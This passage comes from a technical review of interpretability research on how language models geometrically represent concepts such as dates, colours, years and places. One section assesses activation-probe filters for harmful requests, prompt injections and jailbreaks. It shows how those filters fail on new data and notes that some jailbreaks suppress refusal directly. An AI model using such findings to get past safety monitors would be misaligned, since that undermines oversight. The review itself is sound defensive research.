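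Scientific topics are especially prone to this problem because words like "enzyme" and "quark" are almost enough to identify the topic. A classifier that only counted words might do as well as a probe trained on activations. Researchers could compare the two, or test the probe on texts without those words. Comparing the probe's accuracy on real topics and random tags wouldn't rule out reliance on vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but a probe that recognises physics by its jargon would also be selective.

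The effect of reasoning prompts is harder to attribute to topic words, because the content stays the same, but the instruction may still differ. If every prompt in one class contains "think step by step", attention can copy information about those words into the last token's activation, and a hyperplane can separate the classes using that information. Testing on instructions with the same purpose but different wording would help rule this out.

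Near the output, some separability follows from the architecture, because the final matrix scores each token by the dot product of its output vector with the activation. Suppose one set of prompts makes "Sure" more likely than "Sorry", and another set does the reverse. The difference between the two tokens' output vectors gives a direction that separates the sets, apart from the effects of a final rescaling step. Prompts that lead to visibly different answers should therefore become separable in the last layers of any model. This may explain part of what Saglam and colleagues found about separability across layers and for prompts that elicit alignment behaviour.

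### Finding the smallest subspace and removing it

Besides separability, an earlier study tested whether the model used the subspace. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for the smallest subspace of ELMo and BERT activations that encodes a grammatical property. They trained a projection onto d dimensions together with a small neural network that predicted the property from the projected activations. They increased d from 1 and took the smallest value whose accuracy came within five percentage points of the best. The properties included 45 parts of speech and 45 grammatical relations between pairs of words. As controls, they used random labels of the kind Hewitt and Liang had introduced.

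| Layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Relations | Random relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 93% in 5 dimensions | 88% in 256 | 93% in 3 | 40% in 512 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 88% in 6 | 80% in 128 | 90% in 5 | 38% in 256 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85% in 10 | 68% in 256 | 88% in 6 | 20% in 24 |

These low dimensions are more informative than a five-dimensional subspace for six topics would be, because a linear classifier for 45 tags could need up to 44 dimensions. The results with random tags also show that the method doesn't find a small subspace for just any labelling. The network's design alone doesn't explain the result either, since the first layer of an untrained BERT needed 14 dimensions for parts of speech and was less accurate than the trained one, which needed five. However, the subspaces don't correspond to a few individual neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas deleted coordinates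 of BERT's activations one at a time, they had to keep about 512 of the 768 to preserve accuracy on parts of speech.

One exception was the task of finding which word another word depends on, where BERT needed fewer dimensions for the random control than for the real task at every layer (11 against 20 at layer 12, for example). Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control, which has only three possible labels per word, was too easy. The result is a reason not to treat a small dimension as proof of a linguistic feature.

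Their network could also have relied on curved boundaries inside the subspace. When they replaced it with a linear classifier, accuracy was generally lower, but only slightly, so a flat boundary could capture most of the information.

They then removed the subspaces. If the columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, multiplying an activation by

N = I − UUᵀ

deletes its component there and leaves the rest unchanged. They found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of verb and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of noun. BERT then had to fill in a hidden noun or verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the nearest noun has the wrong number. Removing the verb subspace from the last layer weakened BERT's preference for the correct verb form but had little effect on its choice of noun. Removing the noun subspace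 had the opposite effect.

BERT could still predict which part of speech belonged in each gap. Removing the verb subspace lowered the probability it gave to verbs in the verb position only from 0.54 to 0.50, and removing the noun subspace lowered the probability of nouns in the noun position from 0.85 to 0.82. Each removal did specific damage, although it affected less than 1% of the dimensions.

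Hernandez and Andreas changed only the last layer, after which BERT has little left to compute. Their experiment therefore shows that the output depends on these subspaces, but not that earlier layers use them to work out agreement. It is still more informative about the model than a boundary between classes. The equivalent test for topics would be to remove the dimensions that separate physics from biology and check whether the model became worse at continuing physics texts but not at continuing biology texts or using correct grammar.

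### A filter for harmful requests

Saglam and colleagues also applied this geometry by training a small neural network on final-layer activations to recognise harmful requests, so that the system could refuse them. They report that this filter substantially raised refusal rates on malicious queries and prompt injections (instructions an attacker inserts into a model's input) that get past both the model's safety training and external filters that read tokens. Their abstract doesn't give the rates.

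If attacks are chosen because they beat the existing defences, the baseline refusal rate is near zero, so almost any additional filter will look like an improvement. A filter that refused everything would score 100%, so the false alarm rate on harmless requests matters as much. The filter's success also wouldn't confirm linear separability, because a network with a hidden layer can separate classes that are not linearly separable.

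*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tests similar filters, using probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show that such scores may not carry over to new data. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven models, using one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. But one probe for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 99.4% on familiar data, caught only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a dataset not used in training. It correctly classified 94.2% of the harmless requests in another new dataset, but only because it labelled almost all new requests harmless.

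Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to wording. A classifier that counted only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. They also replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of one dataset as harmful. When they rephrased these versions to remove the typical form of the requests, the probe classified 96% correctly. Other classifiers, including one with a hidden layer, also failed on the harmless versions.

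They conclude that reliance on superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their experiments don't establish this. The harmful and harmless training sets differed in wording as well as in harm, so any classifier could separate them by wording alone. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a less severe failure when it tested a linear probe on datasets left out of its training. The probe caught 64.7% of ordinary harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 3.7%, while the guard model LlamaGuard caught 97.4% with a rate of 3.0%. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the probe outperformed LlamaGuard by 31 percentage points.

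Developers have seen the same weakness in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for cyberattack requests take little compute but are fragile, since those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes used alone are less accurate than classifiers built from language models, so developers often combine the two.

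A probe that generalises well could still be detecting any of several properties. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* distinguishes two directions by their effects on behaviour. Steering along one makes a model refuse, while steering along the other changes the model's assessment of how harmful a request is. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal without changing that assessment. On ordinary requests, assessed harm and refusal usually occur together, so a plane that separates harmful from harmless prompts could be tracking either one.

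## Circles, curves and surfaces that represent single concepts

Harmful and harmless requests differ in several ways. Researchers can isolate a single property by choosing a concept with many known values, such as the date, and tracking how the activations move as the value changes. Engels and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to find that a language model uses circular representations of such concepts.

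### When a circle counts as one feature

Any two unrelated features also give a two-dimensional picture when someone plots them together, which is why Engels and colleagues count only irreducible features as truly multi-dimensional. Let f be the point that a feature assigns to an input, and let a rotation and shift split its coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if, for some such split, the parts are independent:

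p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

It is also reducible if the inputs fall into two disjoint groups, in one of which b is always zero.

Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so the tests measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation can achieve. It is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent, so (confusingly) a high value means that the feature does not separate. The mixture index is

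M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all v and c

In two dimensions, the mixture index is the largest share of points that a narrow straight band can contain. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the band extends to either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. Two features that never occur together form an L, and a band along one arm contains at least half the points. On the ideal circle of seven days, no band contains more than two of the seven. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

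### Finding circles among autoencoder atoms

Engels and colleagues searched for candidates without choosing a concept first, by clustering the atoms of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many atoms, each pointing towards a different part of it. With very few atoms, most points on the circle would need more than one at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring atoms have a high cosine similarity, so linking every pair whose similarity is above a threshold puts all the circle's atoms in one cluster, even though those on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

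For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only its atoms, skipped the tokens on which none of those atoms was active, and applied PCA. In GPT-2, days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a loop, as did days and months in Mistral 7B. The loop was usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which set the loop's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

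Engels and colleagues had picked out the clusters for days, months and years by eye, then checked them with the two indices, averaged over several planes. Out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Months fell to 105th under a second way of combining the indices. The indices therefore work as a rough filter, but they don't identify what the other high-scoring clusters represent. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had failed to interpret those clusters or whether few multi-dimensional features exist.

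### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 right, compared with the 7 and 12 expected from guessing.

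Researchers took the activations at the day's token, reduced them to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle on which each day has its own angle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's angle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from another prompt. This method usually worked better than copying only the five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, perhaps because the rest still held traces of the original day.

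At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the circle fitted to the prompts. The old answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 with the plane and −2.58 with the circle, so the new answer scored higher on average in both cases. At layer 6, without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 gave only 0.03. Further tests with points inside and outside the circle indicated that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

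These interventions are good evidence that a plane is enough to represent the day of the week, but weaker evidence that the days form a circle in it, because a linear map could arrange the seven days in a ring even if their directions were orthogonal. The autoencoder plots are better evidence for the circle, since the autoencoder was trained without day labels.

Engels and colleagues also ran a version of Olah's suggested test of whether the gaps between days are meaningful. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and projected the activations onto the plane of the seven days. Activations for "very early" phrases shifted towards the previous day, and those for "very late" phrases shifted towards the next day.

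### The range of shapes

Modell and colleagues found that the years form an open curve rather than a closed loop. They took the GPT-2 reconstructions for 1900 to 1999, rescaled them to length one and plotted them in three dimensions instead of two. The curve bends through all three dimensions. To check that the years lie in order along it, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 along these links. The rank correlation between this distance and the true year was above 0.99.

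*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses a different method to find a curve for the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. The method searches for all the smooth functions of the date that a linear probe can read from an activation, and then for the directions that carry them. If the model had stored dates along a straight line, a probe could read only the date itself, scaled and shifted. Probes could read several other functions, and together these separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For places in the United States, the same method found a bent sheet on which many of the states are roughly separable. Modell fitted both shapes to individual activations from half of the 29,503 works and 17,381 places, and tested them on the other half.

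Bhalla and colleagues used the same template-and-PCA procedure on colours as on days and ages. The colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-like surface, with hue running round it and lightness as the other dimension. Hue alone gives an uneven loop. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) extracted one centroid for each of 100 evenly spaced hues and found that the centroids for the hues people call "green" were close together.

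How neat a colour plot looks depends partly on which colours are included. Modell and colleagues also found a loop of colours in text embeddings from OpenAI, but only after removing pale and very bright colours, names such as fruits and gemstones, and some further outliers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used thousands of colour descriptions written by people, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". It compared the distances between their activations with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour space built to match human perception. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the six models scored between 0 and 0.2. The match peaked in the early to middle layers and collapsed towards the output. At the layers where it peaked, probes could still classify colours with up to 96.7% accuracy. The low match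 suggests that perceived colour accounts for little of how the activations for whole descriptions differ. It doesn't rule out the paraboloid, because Loyola and colleagues used all the dimensions of each activation, averaged over every token of the description.

Researchers have also found spheres in model activations. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) recovered the positions of stars and constellations from seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. In six of the models, a linear map from the top principal components placed held-out objects with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Less obvious concepts, such as emotion and rhyme, have shapes too. *Stories in Space*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B arranges six basic emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are, much as people do. *The World Inside Neural Networks*,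 also from Goodfire, describes a manifold of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end and "wire" at the other.

The list is biased toward concepts whose shape researchers could guess beforehand. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts, could not apply current curved-manifold methods to unordered concepts such as animals.

### Comparing candidate shapes

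Judging by eye whether a plot shows a circle or a horseshoe is unreliable. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) used a score instead in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. Their method, supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), starts from a proposed shape.

Each input first gets a label y between 0 and 1, such as its position in the year. The proposed shape then fixes how far apart any two inputs should be, given the gap δ between their labels:

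- line: δ
- semicircle: 2 sin(πδ/2)
- circle: 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))
- clusters: 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1

1 January and 31 December have a gap of 1. They should be at distance 1 on the line, 2 on the semicircle and 0 on the circle. Classical multidimensional scaling, an older technique, converts the table of ideal distances into coordinates for each input, here in three dimensions. Regression then finds the linear projection W that best maps the activations onto those coordinates. Finally, the method applies W to activations that it has not seen and computes the misfit, which the paper calls stress:

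S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ², over all pairs i < j

Repeating this for every shape and comparing the misfits gives a winner. The paper reports −log S, so higher is better.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts about three people, such as when each was born, that ended in a question like "The oldest is". As a control, they shuffled the labels and fitted the winning shape again. The scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B were:

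| Concept | Best shape | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Season | Clusters | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Historical event | Semicircle | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Frequency | Logarithmic line | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The shuffled scores aren't zero because even a shapeless cloud of points roughly matches some of the distances. For a circle, a round Gaussian cloud in a plane, scaled to fit as well as possible, has a misfit of 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. That gives a score of 1.01, almost exactly what the shuffled dates and times scored. The circle for the time of day therefore fits barely better than no shape, and in Qwen2.5 3B the difference was only 0.07. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the token that states the time, but it had disappeared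 by the end of the prompt, perhaps because these prompts contain a second time that interferes with the first.

The controls show that SMDS doesn't find structure where there is none, but not that the best-scoring shape is the right one. The margins between shapes are small. In repeated resampling of the Llama 3.2 3B data, the misfit for dates was about 10% for the circle, 12% for the semicircle and 16% for the line. Tiblias and colleagues used 500 rounds of resampling to establish that the best shape differed significantly from the rest. But with enough rounds even a tiny difference becomes significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. SMDS can't distinguish shapes at all when there are only two labels. When the question was whether a month is warm or cold, the line, the semicircle and the clusters scored exactly the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

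A low misfit shows only that some projection of the activations looks like a circle. A curve that bends through many dimensions can look like a circle in one projection and a horseshoe in another. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid representations of a concept at once, but a single, more complicated shape would explain the close scores equally well.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found such shapes in arithmetic prompts. One of its candidates, the ribbon, includes the helix and the circle as special cases, so a Bayesian comparison can test whether the data justify the ribbon's extra terms. The ribbon or a torus (the surface of a ring) won all 338 strongly supported comparisons, and the plain circle won only four of the remaining 19. SMDS tests only the shapes on its list, so it would have selected the nearest simple one.

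The phrase at the end of the prompt also affects the result. With the same three birthdays, "The oldest is" produced a circle at the last token, while "The only one born in summer is" produced clusters. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model reshapes the manifold to suit the task. But part of the change comes from the labels, because the season prompts have four labels instead of 365. Their score therefore can't be used to determine whether a circle of dates is still present.

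### Adding noise to the subspace

Tiblias and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the subspace that SMDS finds. They added random noise within the two dimensions of the fitted shape, at the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B and on the last token of the date. Accuracy fell from 81% to 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among three names. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

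This is strong evidence that the two dimensions matter, but little evidence that the circular shape does. Noise would do the same damage if the dates formed a line or clusters in that plane. The random subspaces are also a weak control, since two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space contain almost none of the variation between dates or between anything else. A stronger control would add noise of the same length to a plane that represents some other property of the same token.

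Many models seem to represent dates well but fail to use those representations to answer questions. Qwen2.5 3B's date representations fit a circle better than those of any Llama model, but it answered the date question correctly only 36% of the time. Circle fit and accuracy were correlated across the three instruction-tuned Llama models (0.51), but not across the three models in the main analysis (−0.03).

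### Centroids and the scatter around them

Many plots in this literature show one averaged point for each value of the concept. Averaging removes the effects of context, but it also hides how far individual activations are from the curve. For example, suppose the days lie on an ideal circle of radius r, and the activations for each day scatter around its point with a standard deviation of 3r in each direction of the plane. Neighbouring days are only 0.87r apart, so the seven groups overlap almost completely. Averaging 900 activations per day reduces the error by a factor of √900, or 30, to 0.1r. The seven averages then trace a clean circle, although hardly any individual activations are near it.

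Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, state this limit explicitly. They computed centroids for ordered properties of code, tables and numbers in three models, and measured how much of the variance between centroids lay along a single direction. A high share, they write, is necessary for individual tokens to lie near a line but not sufficient. They also trained probes on individual tokens, which makes it possible to compare the two. In Gemma 2 2B, the best results over all layers were:

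| Property | Variance between centroids along one direction | Probe score on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 98% | 54% accuracy |
| Column in a table | Over 90% | 98% accuracy |
| Row in a table | 74% | 75% accuracy |
| Indentation of code | 64% | 94% accuracy |
| Size of a number | 50% | R² of 0.54 |

Bracket depth has the straightest set of centroids but the least accurate probe (guessing would give 9% accuracy). A probe predicts indentation almost perfectly, even though its centroids need two or three dimensions.

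The 98% for brackets may not reflect an ordered line. At layer 8, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly identical directions, while depth 0 stood apart. If ten of eleven centroids sat at the same point and one lay elsewhere, a single direction would account for all the variance. Bassi and Tomar call the result a one-dimensional manifold with an outlier, but the outlier could be the main reason it looks one-dimensional. Table columns are a safer example, because individual tokens show the same structure as the centroids.

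They also took the top three directions of each set of centroids and swapped a token's position along them with that of a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 92% to 18%, while swapping along three random directions had almost no effect. They point out that this shows where the information is concentrated, not whether the model's output depends on it. It isn't evidence for a shape either, since accuracy also fell sharply for the probe for the size of numbers, even though those centroids follow no clear curve.

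Another problem with centroids is that the shape they form could depend on the choice of contexts, if context affects some values more than others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compared words in neutral and other contexts in Ministral 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that the shift between contexts differed in length and direction from word to word.

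Plotting individual activations solves this only if the inputs vary enough. Tiblias and colleagues measured the average similarity of prompts within various datasets (1 means identical). It was 0.96 for the day and month prompts of Engels and colleagues, and 0.80 to 0.85 for Tiblias and colleagues' own prompts. When prompts are as similar as those of Engels and colleagues, little besides the day and the number of days to add can scatter the points. The autoencoder plots use more varied text, but rebuilding each activation from one cluster of atoms discards the information in the other atoms. Predicting values for new, individual activations is a more demanding test, which Modell applied to release dates and Tiblias and colleagues applied to birthdays. Even there, the misfit of about 10% for the circle of dates combines scatter around the curve with the curve's deviation from a circle.

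## How training data produces these shapes

Circles of months also appear in models much simpler than GPT-2 or Mistral 7B. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports them in word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector, learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These models have no layers and do no arithmetic with dates, so the circle must come from the pair counts. The paper derives the circle's shape from those counts and compares it with activations from Gemma 2 2B.

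### From pair counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. If the two words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is zero for independent words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. A value of 0.6, for example, means about 1.9 times as often.

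In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, chooses vectors whose dot products nearly match this table, so that wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ. The match can't be exact because the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words. The best approximation uses the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every word.

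The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the value of M for two months depends only on the gap between them. January and February, for example, are as closely associated as June and July. Karkada and colleagues found that this was roughly true in English Wikipedia.

### A circle from twelve months

Suppose that M is 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring months, 0.2 for months two apart and zero for the rest, with December next to January. Number the months j = 0 to 11 and consider the wave vⱼ = cos(30°kj), which completes k cycles a year. Multiplying by M adds up the wave's values at nearby months:

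(Mv)ⱼ = vⱼ + 0.6(vⱼ₋₁ + vⱼ₊₁) + 0.2(vⱼ₋₂ + vⱼ₊₂)

Because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, each bracket is a multiple of vⱼ. The sum is therefore λₖvⱼ, where

λₖ = 1 + 1.2 cos(30°k) + 0.4 cos(60°k)

The wave and the matching sine wave are both eigenvectors. Other values for the similarities would change the eigenvalues but not the waves.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Directions | Share of variance after centring |
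|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | 2% |

The wave with zero cycles has the same value for every month, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The top two components are then the cosine and sine with one cycle a year. Plotting one against the other puts month j at an angle of 30°j on a circle of radius √(2 × 2.24/12), or 0.61. A model with room for only three of the twelve directions would keep the constant wave and the two that form this circle.

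A third component adds one of the waves with two cycles a year. The loop's height above the plane of the circle is then proportional to cos 2θ, so it is highest at two opposite points of the year and lowest halfway between them. This bends the circle into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues call a "Pringle". The saddle would explain how the loop of months in Mistral 7B weaves through the third dimension.

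The circle also requires the association between months to fade with distance, because symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the slowest wave comes first. If each month were most strongly associated with the month half a year away, waves with an even number of cycles would have the largest eigenvalues, and the leading pair would put opposite months at the same point. In Wikipedia the association fades roughly exponentially, as e^(−d/σ) for a gap d, so the variance along each wave falls steadily as its frequency rises. If the association drops by a factor of e every three months, the second pair of waves has about 32% of the variance of the first, and the third has 15%.

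*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof from cycles to other symmetries. If the association between objects in the night sky depends on the angle between them, the equivalents of sine and cosine are waves on a sphere. This would explain the spherical arrangement of stars that researchers have found in large language models.

### Why the curves ripple

Suppose the model keeps the waves with up to two cycles a year, which takes five directions. The similarities between months then change as follows:

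| Gap in months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five directions | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The original similarities fall to zero and stay there, but reproducing such an abrupt stop requires high frequencies. Without them, the similarity overshoots, becoming negative at four months and positive again at six, an effect engineers call ringing. Geometrically, the ringing appears as ripples, where the second pair of waves bends the curve out of the plane of the circle and back.

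Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, made the same argument with 150 points to explain a rippled curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. They also produced ripples in a simulation that used no text statistics. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop with two bands of ringing. In three dimensions, the loop looked like the seam of a baseball, much like the loops Modell and colleagues had plotted for colours and dates. A ripple therefore shows that a curve has been squeezed into few dimensions while its neighbouring points stayed close, but it doesn't show what made those points neighbours.

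### Sequences with ends

Years don't wrap around. The first year in a sequence has neighbours on only one side, so the simple proof for months fails at the ends. For years, Karkada and colleagues used a special property of the exponential. Treat the years as a continuous line from x = −1 to x = 1. Any eigenvector f(x) of an exponential similarity then satisfies

f″ = −k²f

apart from a constant due to centring. The solutions are still sines and cosines, but the ends determine which frequencies fit, as they do for a vibrating string. The sine waves, for example, must satisfy tan k = −σk.

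With σ = 1, the first wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the second completes about 1.05. The first mostly rises, so it puts the years roughly in order. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they form a horseshoe, and later waves add ripples.

The embeddings of years from Wikipedia followed the predicted curves, with kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that those years' associations depend on more than the gap between dates.

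The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a curve that is far from straight. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the fit. For evenly spaced points on a loop, Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of a probe using r components falls at least as fast as roughly 1/r. With ten components, the error is at most about 14% of the variance. A successful linear probe for dates is therefore no evidence that the model stores them along a line.

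The same reasoning predicts two-dimensional waves for places. The 48 contiguous US states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the waves numerically from the distances between states. The leading components in Gemma 2 2B resembled these waves, but only after the researchers excluded the first component, which tracked whether a state's name took two tokens.

### Changing the training text

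The most surprising result came from an experiment in which Karkada and colleagues erased the months' associations with each other. They set all 144 month-to-month entries of the Wikipedia table to zero, as if the months were independent, and recomputed the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the PCA, because its other meaning as a verb distorts its vector.)

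The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a peak season tᵢ and letting its frequency at time t be

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

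where g is highest at zero. If two words depend on the season but are otherwise independent, how often they occur together depends only on the gap between their peaks. Translation symmetry then follows from the hidden variable and no longer has to be assumed. With thousands of seasonal words, the yearly wave has such a large eigenvalue that changing 144 entries barely affects it. (Hidden variables can also shape activations in another way, when a model tracks their probabilities as it reads.)

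These proofs cover only word embeddings. The evidence for language models is weaker, because it is a match between shapes rather than a proof. Activations also change with context. In Gemma, the activation for "May" was off the circle when the prompt was only that word, but moved towards the circle over the layers when the prompt said that May was a month.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the data more directly by training transformers with 300 million parameters on altered text. In every language model and word embedding they examined, the starting vectors of the numbers 0 to 999 contain strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. How often each number occurs in the text varies with the same periods, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

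Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to the overall frequencies. The model trained on this text still had the waves, but a linear probe could no longer recover a number's last digit. On the original text, the probe had scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. So the waves needed only the frequencies of single numbers, while the structure that let the probe recover the digit depended on which words and numbers occurred together.

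Training data was not the whole explanation either. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had an even stronger wave of period 10 after training on the same text, yet the probe performed at chance. The averages for the ten final digits were far apart, but the individual numbers scattered so widely around them that the groups overlapped. Plots of centroids can hide this kind of overlap because they show only the averages.

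### Distance along the manifold

Modell and colleagues start from the concept rather than from text statistics. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the shorter way round the calendar, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. A feature that is only present or absent has a single value. A hierarchical feature can use distances along a tree.

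They then make two hypotheses. The first is that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously. For a bounded set of values, this means that the manifold has the same topology as the concept: a cycle becomes a loop and a timeline becomes an open curve, however much either one bends. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the values:

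cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

The theorem follows from a short calculation. Two unit vectors u and v satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2(u · v). Since g(0) = 1, a small step d in the concept moves the representation by a squared distance of about −2g′(0)d². Any path is a chain of small steps, so

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

If the similarity were 1 − 0.02d² for dates d months apart, each month would cover 0.2 units of length along the curve. The theorem doesn't apply to straight-line distances, because a curve can bend so that distant values end up close together.

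To test this, Modell and colleagues measured the length of the manifold between points by following nearest-neighbour links, as in their check on the order of the years. For dates in OpenAI's text embeddings, this length had a correlation of 0.97 with distance on the calendar. For colours, they considered the match only weakly plausible. The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 did not match the calendar, because recent years were too far apart. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. But they chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance. A stronger test would be to check whether the same formula fits a newer model when 2019 is replaced with that model's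 release year.

Translation symmetry in the text would give a reason for the second hypothesis, since both make similarity depend on distance alone. But the two theories don't fit together perfectly. If similarity falls as e^(−d/σ), a small step d moves the representation by a squared distance of about 2d/σ, so the step's length is proportional to √d instead of d. The total length of a path divided into n steps is then proportional to √n, which grows without limit as the steps get finer. The theorem fails for such a curve, but it can hold once the model or the researcher keeps only a few waves, because a sum of a few waves is smooth. This may be why Modell and colleagues generally had to project their data onto a few dimensions before the distances matched. They offer a different explanation, that similarity in meaning is richer than any simple distance.

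They also suggest that the curves might bend because bending makes more computations easy, a reason unrelated to text statistics. A later layer can read only linear functions of an activation. If a value z lies along a short arc, the layer can read z itself. If the curve also has coordinates for z² and z³, the layer can read any cubic function of z.

### Correlated features in superposition

Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with independent features and treated overlap between feature directions as noise. They noticed that correlated features sometimes merged in a way that resembled PCA, but they had no general theory of such cases. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between correlated features can be helpful.

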